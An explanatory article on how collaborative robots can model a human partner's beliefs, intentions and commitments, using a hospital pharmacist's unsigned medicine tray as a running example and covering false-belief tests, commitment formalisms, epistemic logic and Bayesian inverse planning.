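# How robots can model a human partner's beliefs and intentions and respond to broken commitments and unethical orders

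## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Human-robot collaboration is the study of how people and robots work together towards a shared goal, in places such as hospitals, factories and homes. Each partner relies on the other to do part of the job. Sooner or later a person will fail to do their part, or will order the robot to do something unethical. How the robot should respond depends a good deal on what the person knows, believes and intends, which sensors cannot measure directly.

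In an invented example, Mira, a hospital pharmacist, has agreed to check and sign each medicine tray before a robot delivers it to the wards. One morning a tray reaches the loading point without a signature. The robot's camera can show only that the signature box on the label is empty.

The robot should hold the tray whatever the reason for the missing signature, but the reason affects what it should say, to whom, and how soon. If Mira thinks she signed for the tray, perhaps because she did and a technician then replaced a damaged label, she will not come back to it, so the robot should tell her the signature is missing. If a nurse called her away to an emergency halfway through the check, she knows the tray still needs her signature and means to finish. A reminder adds nothing and may interrupt something urgent, so the robot would do better to deliver the other trays and look for a second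 pharmacist if the ward cannot wait. If she was running late and decided to skip the check, a reminder will not help either, because she has not forgotten. The robot has to say that the tray will not leave without the check, and someone who supervises the pharmacy may need to know.

Later in the day, Mira orders the robot to record the tray as signed. The entry would be false whatever her reason. If she still believes she signed, she thinks she is correcting the log, and showing her the label may clear up the mistake. If she knows she didn't sign, she is asking the robot to help falsify a safety record, and a nurse who relies on it might give a patient the wrong dose. The case therefore raises questions about what Mira owes, given the missing signature, and what the robot owes her and the patients when she gives this order.

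### Belief, desire and intention

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict what they do. A belief is what a person takes to be true, rightly or wrongly, and a desire is how the person would like things to be. Rakoczy (2022), reviewing how the ability develops in children, gives the example of someone lifting heavy weights. The behaviour looks unpleasant and pointless until an observer assumes that the person wants to get fit and believes that lifting weights makes people fit. Mira's skipped check makes sense in the same way if she wants to catch up and believes that the tray is identical to yesterday's.

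Rakoczy identifies four features of a mature theory of mind. The first is understanding that another person's view can differ from one's own, as when Mira cannot see the loading point. The second is understanding that the two views can be incompatible, as when Mira wants the tray to go now and the ward sister wants it to wait. The third is understanding that a false belief can still guide action, as when a man takes an umbrella because he wrongly thinks it is raining. The fourth, which Rakoczy calls aspectuality, is easier to overlook. People think of things under particular descriptions, so Mira may know that she left tray 12 unsigned without knowing that tray 12 is the one already on the robot. A robot therefore needs to record which descriptions of the tray Mira knows, as well as that she knows about it.

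An intention is a goal or plan that a person has settled on. Some philosophers tried to reduce intention to a combination of desires and beliefs, but Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) rejects that approach. Bratman argues that people are planners who sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. If Mira has two equally urgent trays in front of her and decides to start with the left one, her desires and beliefs have not changed, yet the robot can now plan around her choice. Bratman (1987) develops this into a theory in which intentions are elements of partial plans. Mira can intend to sign the trays this morning without having decided on the order or the exact time, and an observer who mistakes these gaps for a lack of intention will misjudge her.

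### The false-belief test

If a person's belief is true, an observer can predict what the person will do without considering the belief at all. Ask where Mira will go for a tray that is still on the shelf where she left it, and anyone who knows where the tray is will give the right answer. The two ways of answering come apart only when the belief is false. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test for children on that fact. Baratgin, Dubois-Sage and colleagues (2020), in *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task*, set out the usual procedure (the colours of the cupboards vary from one telling to another):

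1. The experimenter tells the child a story, with pictures, in which a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the green cupboard and goes out to play.
2. While Maxi is outside, his mother moves the chocolate to the blue cupboard. The child learns of the move. Maxi does not.
3. Maxi comes back for his chocolate, and the experimenter asks where he will look for it.
4. A child who answers "green" then has to say where the chocolate really is. A child who answers "blue" has to say where Maxi put it at the beginning.

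The correct answer is green. To give it, the child has to set aside what they know about the chocolate and answer based on what Maxi has seen. The follow-up questions check that the child understood the story and remembers it.

According to Wimmer and Perner's abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds who heard two such stories answered correctly in both, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. Poor memory explains few of the errors, since the 4- to 6-year-olds who answered incorrectly had forgotten the original location in only about 20% of cases.

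As the stories continued, the character wanted either to deceive a rival about where the object was or to tell a friend the truth. A character with a false belief who tries to deceive a rival will accidentally send them to where the object actually is. Children who had answered the search question correctly got this right 85% of the time, whatever their age. They combined the character's belief and intention to work out what the character would say, and a robot needs to do the same. If Mira says "that tray is signed" about the unsigned tray, her statement is false, but it is a lie only if she believes the tray is unsigned.

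The replaced label poses the same problem as the moved chocolate. Mira signs, the technician changes the label while she is at the counter, and the camera detects an empty signature box. A robot that tracks only the state of the tray will predict that Mira is coming back to sign, and will wait. A robot that separately tracks what Mira has seen will predict that she is not coming, and can tell her about the new label.

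How much the original test reveals about young children is debatable. Baratgin and colleagues suspected that three-year-olds think the adult is checking, as a teacher would, whether they know where the chocolate really is. They gave the unchanged story to 62 three-year-olds, some with a human experimenter and others with NAO, a small humanoid robot. They introduced the robot as ignorant and slow but trying to learn, and made the child its mentor. Significantly more children passed with the robot, so at least some failures come from how children understand the question. This probably does not explain all the failures, because Rakoczy reports that children master several differently built tasks at about the age of four. In one, children find a pen in an egg carton and are asked what they had expected to find there, and younger children say they had expected a pen.

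Instead of asking questions, researchers have also measured where people look before a character acts. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) did this across many laboratories in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*. The glances of 703 adults differed depending on whether the character knew what had happened. The glances of 521 toddlers did not differ as predicted, which may reflect either what toddlers understand or how the task measured it. Ignorance is a simpler state than false belief, and the two have different consequences for a robot. Mira will probably go and look if she is unsure whether she signed, but she won't if she is wrongly certain.

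Programmers have since adapted the test for machines. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes versions set in a simulated grid. The experimenters change the position of an object that one agent prefers, and a model has to predict whether the agent will head for the old place or the new one. Critics question how far success on such tests carries over to a working robot.

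### What partners owe each other

The empty box is a failure on Mira's part only if she owed a signature, and a record of her beliefs does not by itself establish that. Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019), in *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, say that a commitment exists when one party has assured another that she will act in a certain way, the other expects it as a result, and both know this. If the robot had only inferred from its logs that Mira tends to sign trays, there would be no commitment, because she would have given no assurance.

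An obligation is what a person or robot ought to do because of a commitment, a role, a rule or a moral norm. A norm is a shared moral, social or legal standard of what people must, may or must not do. Mira probably has several obligations to sign. She promised to do so for the joint task, her post requires it, and the hospital has its own rule about medicines. The overlap matters because whoever receives a promise can normally release the person who made it, but no partner on the loading bay can waive the hospital's rule.

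A breach is a failure to meet an obligation, whatever the cause. Every version of the unsigned tray case involves a breach, including the one in which Mira is helping in an emergency and nobody would blame her. With this broad definition, a robot can recognize that an obligation is unmet before it knows why.

A designer has to distinguish two meanings of "expect", which Fernandez Castro and colleagues illustrate with everyday examples. A descriptive expectation is a prediction. If a friend who always orders beer orders something else one evening, you may be surprised, but you have no complaint. A normative expectation is one whose violation brings blame, a request for reasons or some other sanction. For example, you expect a friend to give up his seat on the subway to an older person, and you may feel entitled to object if he stays seated. "Blame" here covers any negative reaction meant to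 correct someone's conduct, whether or not the norm involved is a moral one.

Predictions and normative expectations can conflict. Suppose the logs show that Mira misses one tray in ten on Friday afternoons. A robot that only makes predictions will adjust its estimate, and after a few months it will treat an unsigned Friday tray as ordinary. A robot that also has a normative expectation can foresee the lapse, plan for it, and still raise it with her. Whether a machine can itself be owed anything is a harder question, but the pharmacy case depends little on the answer, because the patients are owed the check and the robot can object on their behalf.

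The two are still linked. Ross and Wang, in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, report a broad consensus that norms are conditional and rest on expectations of both sorts. If that is right, a pharmacy where half of the trays go out unsigned may have only a weak norm of signing, whatever the written procedure requires, and a robot that learns its standards by watching the staff will learn that weak norm.

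### From chimpanzees to robot partners

The term "theory of mind" comes from work on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) said that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody observes such states directly and because attributing them can be used to predict behaviour.

Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched 30-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were, for instance, hanging out of reach or outside the bars. The trainer froze the last five seconds, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving her cues. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came from one problem, in which the man had to unload cement blocks from a box before he could move it.

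Premack and Woodruff favoured the interpretation that Sarah saw a man who wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They acknowledged that she might instead have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or choosing what she would have done in the man's place, and their first experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. Thirty years later, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but none at that date that they understand false beliefs. Researchers using eye tracking have since reported signs of false-belief understanding in apes. The same ambiguity applies to robots, because a robot that predicts its partner well on a routine job may have learnt the routine without learning anything about the partner.

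Scassellati's *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*, a 2000 conference paper that became a journal article in 2002, brought the idea into robotics. Scassellati worked at MIT on Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, arms and torso, and proposed to build the ability up in the order in which infants seem to acquire it. The proposal drew on two theories. Alan Leslie's distinguishes events explained by mechanics, by goals and by beliefs. In Simon Baron-Cohen's, detecting goals and eye direction leads to shared attention, which in turn leads to an understanding of belief. Cog could find faces and eyes and turn towards them. Software to tell living things from objects by their motion was still being built, gaze following was only planned, and nothing on the robot represented a belief. Scassellati acknowledged these limits, and the paper's influence comes more from the research programme it proposed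 than from what Cog could do.

Meanwhile, robots were taking on jobs that needed a person's participation. From 2002 to 2005, a robot called Rackham guided visitors around a space museum in France. Fernandez Castro and colleagues use "joint action" to mean two or more participants coordinating what they do in space and time to bring about a change. A guided tour is a joint action in this sense, so Rackham could follow its route perfectly and still fail if the visitor wandered off. The user of a tool is responsible for the result, but a guide and a visitor depend on each other to keep going. Rackham's software registered whether the visitor had agreed to the tour, but it hardly used that information after the start.

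### The order of the task

Before any tray arrives, Mira and her robot have to agree on who checks what and by when, in terms definite enough that an empty signature box counts as a breach. While they work, the robot has to track what Mira has seen, what she believes about each tray and what she intends to do next. When a signature is missing, the robot has to work out why before it can sensibly choose whether to tell her, wait, find someone else or object.

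Handling an order takes a separate series of steps. The robot has to check what Mira is asking for and whether doing it would break a norm, then weigh the likely harm against the consequences of refusing and the chance that it has misread the situation. If it refuses, it has to explain why in a way that Mira understands, so that she can correct a mistake, whether hers or the robot's. Because the robot may be wrong, the hospital must decide beforehand who may override a refusal and which refusals nobody on the ward may override.

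## Setting up a commitment so that a breach can be recognised

Since the early 1990s, researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several independent programs have to work together, have been writing promises in a form that software can check. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, use a notation with four slots:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

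The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition becomes true. Mira's promise about one tray could look like this:

C(Mira, robot, *tray 12 is on the checking bench by 9:00*, *a pharmacist has checked tray 12 and the signature is on its label at 9:30*)

Small changes to the wording of the result alter what counts as a breach. If it read "Mira signs tray 12 by 9:30" and a technician replaced the label after she signed, she would have kept the promise, and the robot would be holding an unsigned tray with no breach on record. Under the longer wording, the same events are a violation even though Mira did her part. That is acceptable as long as nobody treats a violation as proof of fault. "The log shows tray 12 as signed" would be a bad choice because the robot could satisfy it by making the false entry that Mira orders later in the day. Telang and colleagues also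 leave open who brings about the result, so a second pharmacist's signature would also count.

A commitment is active from the moment the debtor creates it. An active commitment is "conditional" until its condition becomes true, and "detached" after that.

| State | What puts a commitment there | Tray 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | The debtor creates it before the condition is true | Mira has agreed, but the tray is not on her bench yet |
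| Detached | The condition becomes true | The tray arrives at 8:50, and Mira now owes the check |
| Satisfied | The result comes about | The signature is on the label at 9:30 |
| Violated | The condition was true but the result no longer can be, or the debtor cancels after the condition came true | 9:30 passes with an empty box |
| Expired | The condition can no longer come true | 9:00 passes and nobody has brought the tray |
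| Terminated | The creditor releases the debtor, or the debtor cancels before the condition is true | Mira says at 8:30 that she cannot do it |
| Pending | The debtor suspends it | Mira asks for a pause during a fire drill |

The robot needs the deadlines to tell whether Mira has failed. A violation requires that the result can never come true, and without the 9:30 deadline the tray could always be signed later. The 9:00 deadline protects Mira, since she has not failed at anything if the tray never reaches her.

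Only the creditor can release the debtor. The robot must not be able to waive the hospital's rule on medicines, so the designer should either store the rule separately, where the robot cannot cancel it, or make the hospital the creditor. Telang and colleagues also leave penalties to the organisation. For example, an online marketplace closes the account of a buyer who does not pay.

One party's promise also does not commit the other party to anything in return. A merchant who offers a coffee for $9 has not committed the customer to buying it. If the robot promises to have signed trays on the ward by 10:00, that is a second commitment, with the robot as debtor.

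Mira made one promise about all the trays, but the robot needs a separate record for each one. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) describes the same arrangement for repeated purchases, where each acceptance creates a separate commitment whose details stay fixed while it lasts. A designer can still write the general form only once. *Tosca* (2017) describes Cupid, a language in which deadlines can run from an earlier event. In its example, the customer has ten units of time to pay after the merchant's quote, and the merchant then has five to ship after payment. The commitment expires if the customer pays late, and the merchant violates it by shipping late. In the pharmacy, the deadline could be 40 minutes after the tray arrives on the bench.

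### Evidence that a promise is broken

Evidence of a breach can be weak, as when glare on a label makes a box look empty on camera. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, address this problem in teams of language-model agents that delegate work to each other. The delegating agent may mark a commitment as violated only after verifying that the outcome is missing or that the other agent broke an agreed constraint. A proposal begins as "requested", which does not yet oblige the other agent to do the work, and becomes "agreed" when that agent accepts the same version of the terms.

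They also use "expired" differently, for a commitment whose deadline passed before anyone resolved it. If the camera was off at 9:30, their system would record tray 12 as expired. In a hospital system built on the scheme of Telang and colleagues, the same word would mean that Mira never owed the check.

In tests with teams of sixteen agents, the method beat strong rival methods by up to 18.7 points on tasks. It also gained 10.2 points on a combined measure of how well agents reported failures, reacted to them, recovered and finished the work. Those agents all follow the protocol, but Mira won't send numbered acceptances, so the robot has to infer much of the same information from what she says and does.

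A robot can suspect a problem before the deadline. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) proposes monitoring the debtor's actions for signs that they no longer serve the promised result. Mira walking away from the bench at 9:05 might be such a sign, but she could be leaving for an emergency or for a coffee, so the robot should ask her why.

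### When one partner knows something the other does not

The four slots don't specify what Mira should do if she realises at 9:10 that she won't finish in time, but joint intention theory, which Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed, does. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives the example of two drivers, A and B, where A leads until B knows the way home. Suppose each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. Even considerate drivers can lose each other like this, because each has to guess what the other's movements mean.

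The theory's remedy is a stronger kind of commitment. It relies on mutual belief, meaning that both partners believe something, believe that the other believes it, and so on. Partners x and y are jointly committed to a goal p when:

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want p to become true.
3. They mutually believe that each has p as a "weak goal", and this lasts until they mutually believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that their reason for pursuing it has gone.

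A weak goal allows for private discoveries. With BEL for belief, MB for mutual belief, ◇ for "eventually" and □ for "always", x has p as a weak goal relative to y when one of these holds:

- ¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p): x does not believe that p is true, and wants it to become true.
- BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p)): x believes that p is true, and wants this to be mutually believed.
- BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p)): x believes that p will never be true, and wants this to be mutually believed.

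At 9:10 Mira moves from the first case to the third. She now believes the goal is impossible and can no longer pursue it, so strictly speaking the joint commitment is over. She is still committed to telling the robot, until they share that belief. If she says nothing, the robot can recognise her silence as a failure separate from the missing signature.

Whoever carries out a commitment must also communicate success. Levesque and colleagues point out that a party to a contract must be prepared to show that the work is done, which is why contracts normally specify concrete deliverables. Mira's signature shows that she did a check nobody else saw. In the case of the replaced label, she did the check and reported it, but the report was lost.

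The theory also doesn't allow the robot to drop the goal merely because it suspects Mira has. If it takes the tray to another pharmacist at 9:15 without telling her, she may come back to an empty bench, so it should contact her first.

This works less well in an emergency. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that partners can always reach mutual belief eventually, but a pharmacist giving chest compressions can't send a message. They suggest building an expiry time into the reason for the commitment. If both sides know that the arrangement lapses at 9:30, the robot can look for someone else after that without contacting her first.

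Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, are less strict about communication. Their theory, SharedPlans, is about how partners divide up a task whose details they have not fully worked out. In their main example, Kate and Dan make dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes the lasagne, and they make the dessert together. Neither needs the other's full recipe, but they can't both use the same pan at once. To have a collaborative plan, a group needs:

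- mutual belief about how to do the task, even if only in part
- individual intentions that the whole task be done and that the others succeed in their parts
- individual or shared plans for each part.

The second item involves the difference between intending to do something and intending that something be the case. Dan intends to make lasagne, and he intends that Kate's appetiser turn out well. He can't carry out the second intention by cooking the appetiser himself, but it gives him a reason to tell her that he needs the pan. In the pharmacy, a robot built this way would warn Mira that its next delivery is about to block her bench.

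If Kate finds she cannot make the appetiser but still wants the dinner to happen, she will tell Dan, provided she thinks it will help. If she drops out of the dinner, SharedPlans does not require her to tell him, though she may do so because of other intentions, such as wanting Dan to cook with her again. Joint intention theory does require her to tell him, which Grosz and Kraus consider too rigid. They note that some people explain themselves when they opt out and others do not, and that designers can build agents of either sort.

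The stricter rule seems better for medicine trays, because a partner who withdraws without saying so could leave a patient without a dose. The hospital should ask both Mira and the robot to report a failure as soon as they know of it. SharedPlans is more useful for dividing the morning's work, and as a warning that a partner who has given up may say nothing.

### Reducing uncertainty and creating a right to demand

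Fernandez Castro and colleagues compare two accounts of what commitments are for. In John Michael and Elisabeth Pacherie's functional approach, commitments make joint action easier by reducing three kinds of uncertainty.

Motivational uncertainty is about whether the partner wants to take part. The robot may not know whether Mira is willing to check trays on top of her work at the counter. Instrumental uncertainty is about how to proceed, including who does what, where and when. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) gives the example of two flatmates who both want a clean living room. One wants to use ecological products that someone has to go out and buy, while the other wants to use the cheap ones they have at home. Common ground uncertainty can remain even after the partners agree on all of this, because they may not know that they agree. For example, the robot may not know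 that Mira has told the ward sister she will sign the trays.

Fernandez Castro and Pacherie's normative approach focuses on the obligations that commitments create and the partner's right to demand that they be met. One of Mira's habits might reduce uncertainty as much as a promise would, but it gives the robot no right to demand that she keep to it.

Fernandez Castro and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, and this seems right for design. The functional approach helps a designer decide what to settle before work starts, and the normative approach helps them decide what the robot may ask for after a violation.

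In a talk listed in the Collective Intentionality Conference's *Norms and commitments in human-robot cooperative interactions* (2020), Raul Hakli argues that robots lack the autonomy needed for moral responsibility, and so are not, strictly speaking, proper subjects of social commitments. Hakli still allows people to treat them as social partners for practical purposes. If Hakli is right, the robot's "promise" to deliver by 10:00 is really the hospital's, and there is another reason to make the hospital the creditor and have the robot keep the record on the hospital's behalf.

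### Rackham and its visitor

The original software of Rackham, the museum guide, kept three records about commitment. The first was Rackham's own commitment, which began when it decided to give the tour. The second was its belief that the visitor knew about that commitment, formed after it announced the tour. The third was its belief that the visitor was committed too, formed when the visitor agreed.

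The framework that Fernandez Castro and colleagues proposed in 2019 extends this work into the tour itself. It gives the robot two expectations to manage: that the visitor will follow, and that the robot will adapt its speed to the visitor. Each calls for two abilities:

- **Showing** what it expects of the visitor, for instance by saying "please follow me".
- **Monitoring** whether the visitor is in fact following.
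- **Anticipating** what the visitor may expect of the robot, for instance by asking whether they are in a hurry and offering to go faster.
- **Reinforcing** that expectation along the way, for instance with small back-and-forth movements that show it is still committed to the tour.

The other half of the framework covers how the robot reacts and repairs the joint task when an expectation fails.

In the pharmacy, the robot could show its expectation by saying "Tray 12 is here, and I need it checked and signed by 9:30" when the tray arrives. It could monitor the label and the bench, anticipate Mira's expectations by telling her that it will wait at the loading point until 9:30, and reinforce them by displaying the place it is keeping free for tray 12. The framework doesn't specify how far behind a visitor must fall before they have stopped following. A designer still has to set such limits,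 and the commitment notation is a good place to write them down.

Fernandez Castro and colleagues had not implemented the framework when they published it. LAAS-CNRS, the Toulouse laboratory where three of the four worked, has since built some of it. Its *WP4 Joint Action Planning and Execution* describes JAHRVIS, an open-source program from 2022 that supervises a robot's work with a person and is not specific to one task. In 2023 Ely Repiso, Guillaume Sarthou and Aurélie Clodic demonstrated a system that uses commitments in a simulated shop. The robot handles uncertainty about whether a customer wants to start, continue or end the interaction, whether to give directions or lead the way, and whether the customer knows which products are available. The laboratory has also adapted a planner so that a guide robot goes back to call a person who has stopped.

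The shop demonstration shows that a robot can manage all three kinds of uncertainty in one interaction. Because it ran in simulation, it can't show whether real customers would understand the robot's signals or feel bound by what they had agreed to.

### Agreements that are vague, impossible or missing

People leave many of their commitments unspoken. Michael notes in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment* that it is not well understood how people identify commitments and judge their strength. Even explicit agreements can be very brief. In an example from *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gina asks Harry, "Shall we go to the library this afternoon?", and his answer, "Sure", is enough for them to share an intention. The same work holds that a shared intention can also arise without an agreement.

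It is difficult for a robot to tell whether someone has made a commitment. When it parks at the bench and Mira nods, she may be agreeing to check the tray or just acknowledging that she has seen it. If she has signed every tray for two months, a human colleague might fairly assume that she has taken on the job, but she may only have been covering for someone on leave. The robot can avoid guessing by asking her whether she will check the trays that week.

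An agreement may also be clear but impossible to keep. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) opens with a household robot called Bobby that abandons an errand as soon as someone gives it another. After a software update, it retains its commitments but postpones them. After another, it starts three hours of cleaning at noon and misses the shopping it had committed to do at two. Bobby needed to know how long each job would take as well as when it was due. The same applies to Mira's trays. If twenty trays arrive at 9:00, all due by 9:30, and each takes three minutes to check, she can finish only ten in time. A robot that works this out at 9:00 can agree new times with her then, instead of recording ten violations at 9:30.

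The most serious mistake is to assume an agreement that the person never made. Suppose a manager tells the robot that Mira is checking the trays, but she has swapped shifts and nobody has told her about the job. The robot creates the commitment and, when 9:30 passes, reports her for breaking a promise she never made. Both formal approaches rule this out: Telang and colleagues don't allow one agent to commit another, and Levesque and colleagues hold that there is no joint commitment if only one side thinks there is.

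Robots can make a similar mistake in their movements. *Learning to Assist* (2026) uses "false commitment" to mean a robot arm handing over an object too early, not breaking a promise. The arm faced an idle person in eight five-minute trials at each setting. False commitments generally increased when the arm carried out more of its planned movements before checking again, and a steering correction reduced them significantly.

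For spoken agreements, the robot can use the "requested" state from Nguyen and colleagues to record the manager's statement as a request until Mira accepts it. Before she accepts, an empty signature box is a reason to hold the tray and find out who is checking it, but not to say that Mira has failed.

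## Tracking what the partner believes and intends

When Mira accepts the job, the robot learns what she knows and intends at that moment, but both can change within minutes. A technician may move a tray while she is at the counter, or she may decide to leave the last few trays until after lunch.

Some methods infer a person's beliefs from what the person has seen and heard, while others infer the beliefs and goals that would explain the person's actions. The pharmacy robot needs both kinds of method. It can't tell from what Mira has seen whether she means to sign, and she would walk to the door the same way whether she thought she had finished or had decided to skip the check.

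### A separate record for each person

In the simplest method, the robot keeps one list of facts for itself and another for each person. It puts every event it detects on its own list, but adds the event to a person's list only if that person could see it or somebody told them about it.

Say Mira leaves tray 12 on bench A at 9:05 and goes to the counter. At 9:07 the technician moves it to bench B. The robot's list and the technician's now show the tray on bench B, but Mira's still shows it on bench A. By comparing the lists, the robot can predict that she will go back to the wrong bench, and it can tell her that the tray is on bench B. It then corrects her list.

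In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander (2020) trace this design to two earlier robots. Cynthia Breazeal's group built one in 2009 that filtered everything it perceived according to who else could have perceived it. In 2014, Grégoire Milliez and colleagues used a 3D model of the surroundings to work out what each person could see from where they stood. Both robots could solve a simple false-belief task.

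In *An Implemented Theory of Mind to Improve Human-Robot Shared Plans Execution*, Devin and Alami (2016) describe a robot that carries out a plan with a person, using estimates of what the person knows. To try to intrude less, the robot uses these estimates to detect when a difference in knowledge calls for speech. A pharmacy robot that announced every difference would tell Mira about every tray anyone moved. It could instead mention tray 12 only if her next job is to check it.

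That robot could react to a difference only after it arose, but Rachid Alami's group has since built planners that anticipate differences. The planner in Favier, Shekhar and Alami's *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning on Human Mental State* (2022) tracks how each partner's beliefs would change as the plan unfolds, and decides whether and when the robot should say something to realign them. Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024), in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*, extended the approach to jobs in which the partners are together only some of the time, as Mira and her robot are.

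Planning ahead helps most with facts people can't check by looking. If a robot salts a pan of water while the cook is out of the room, the cook will probably assume nobody has salted it. Mira will notice a missing tray as soon as she returns to the bench, but not that a vial spent the night in a fridge that was too warm, so the robot should plan to tell her about the vial.

### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

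A single list for each person can't record what the technician thinks Mira knows, which the robot may need to decide whether to speak. If the technician realises that Mira hasn't heard about the new label, he will probably tell her himself, but if he wrongly thinks she watched him replace it, nobody will tell her unless the robot does.

A designer could add a list of what the technician thinks is on Mira's list, but would have to decide in advance how many layers to build. The earlier robots that Dissing and Bolander reviewed all stopped at the first layer. Dissing and Bolander instead used dynamic epistemic logic, a formal way to represent how events change beliefs, and ran it on Pepper, a humanoid robot.

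In this logic, the record consists of possible worlds, or ways things might be. One of them is marked as the actual world. For each person, arrows lead from each world to the worlds the person would consider possible there. A person believes something if it is true in every world their arrows lead to from the actual world.

Before the technician touches tray 12, the record needs only one world, in which the tray is on bench A. Both people's arrows lead from that world back to itself, so both believe the tray is there and each believes that the other thinks so too. Mira is at the counter, and neither can see the other. The technician then moves the tray:

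technician: {−On(tray 12, bench A), +On(tray 12, bench B)}

The minus sign makes a fact false and the plus sign makes one true. The robot updates the record in four steps:

1. It makes two copies of the world. In the "old" copy the tray is still on bench A, and in the "new" copy it is on bench B.
2. It marks the new copy as the actual world.
3. It works out who observed the move, which means the technician and anyone who was looking at him. Mira was not.
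4. It draws the arrows. From the new world, an observer's arrow leads back to the new world, and anyone else's leads to the old one. From the old world, everyone's arrow leads back to the old world.

| World | Where tray 12 is | Technician's arrow leads to | Mira's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| New (actual) | Bench B | New | Old |
| Old | Bench A | Old | Old |

The robot can now answer questions about beliefs by following arrows from the actual world. Mira's arrow leads to the old world, so she falsely believes the tray is on bench A. Following the technician's arrow and then Mira's also leads to the old world, so he believes that she thinks the tray is on bench A. Following Mira's arrow and then the technician's leads there too, so she believes that he thinks it is on bench A. The robot can follow any number of arrows, so the method has no fixed limit on how deeply beliefs can be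 nested.

Dissing and Bolander tested the robot on a live version of the false-belief task, with coloured cubes and lidded boxes. In 25 experiments with fifty people unfamiliar with the robot, it correctly identified their false beliefs every time. In most experiments, though, the robot missed at least one action and participants had to repeat it, usually because they had moved a cube too fast for the cameras to read its marker. In a pharmacy, a missed event would leave the record wrong, because the technician would not know that he needed to move a tray again.

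The robot also passed a harder test that the researchers had worked out on paper and then acted out in front of it. Two people each move a cube to box 2 while the other is out of the room, and in between a third person moves it back to box 1. Both end up knowing the cube is in box 2, but each wrongly thinks the other believes it is in box 1. Nobody had programmed the robot specifically for this task.

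The robot also used its record to decide when to speak. If a person said they had come for a certain cube, or reached for a box, the robot checked whether they had a false belief about that cube or box and stayed silent if they did not.

The system treats everyone in the room as seeing everyone else, so if Mira has her back turned, the robot will still count her as having watched the move. The logic can express that she was not looking, but the robot would have to track her gaze to detect this.

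The other problem is how to correct Mira's false belief. In the record above, the only world she considers possible is the old one. If the robot tells her that the tray is on bench B, a standard update rules that world out and leaves her with none, so by the definition of belief she then believes everything. Dissing and Bolander say that recovery from a false belief needs a richer model, which ranks worlds by how plausible a person finds them. A robot that keeps simple lists of beliefs can overwrite the entry. For one pharmacist and a few trays, that convenience probably matters more than the richer model's extra depth.

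### Working back from actions

Neither kind of record shows what Mira is trying to do. Inverse planning infers beliefs and goals by asking which ones would make the observed actions sensible. In 2011 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a version of it based on Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives:

P(belief, goal | actions) ∝ P(belief, goal) × P(actions | belief, goal)

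The left side is the probability of a combination of belief and goal, given what the person did. The first term on the right is the prior, or how probable the combination seemed before the person acted. The second is the likelihood, or how probable the actions would be if the person had that belief and goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The robot multiplies the two terms for every combination, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

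To calculate the likelihood, the robot needs a model of how people choose. A common one has them choose each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × Q)

where Q is the value of the action to someone with that belief and goal, and β is how consistently the person picks the better action.

Suppose Mira is standing between the signing screen and the door. The robot considers two goals, signing and leaving, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It sets β to 2. A step is worth −3 if it takes her towards the place she wants to reach and −4 if it takes her away from it. The values are negative because walking takes effort.

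She takes a step towards the screen. If she means to sign, the probability of that step is

exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−8)) ≈ 0.88

If she means to leave, it is about 0.12. The probability that she means to sign is now

(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

A second step towards the screen, with the same values, raises the probability to about 0.98. The size of each update depends only on the gap between the two values. Here the gap is 1, so each step multiplies the odds by exp(2), or about 7.4.

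This example leaves out her beliefs, which can change what a walk means. Suppose the robot gives equal chances to three explanations:

- Mira knows that the tray is unsigned and means to sign it.
- She wrongly believes that she has signed it, and is moving on.
- She knows that it is unsigned and has decided to leave it.

When she takes a step towards the door, the probability that she intends to sign falls from 0.33 to 0.06, and the probabilities of the other two intentions rise to 0.47 each. Further steps will bring both close to 0.5 but can never show which of the two she has, because she would walk the same way with either.

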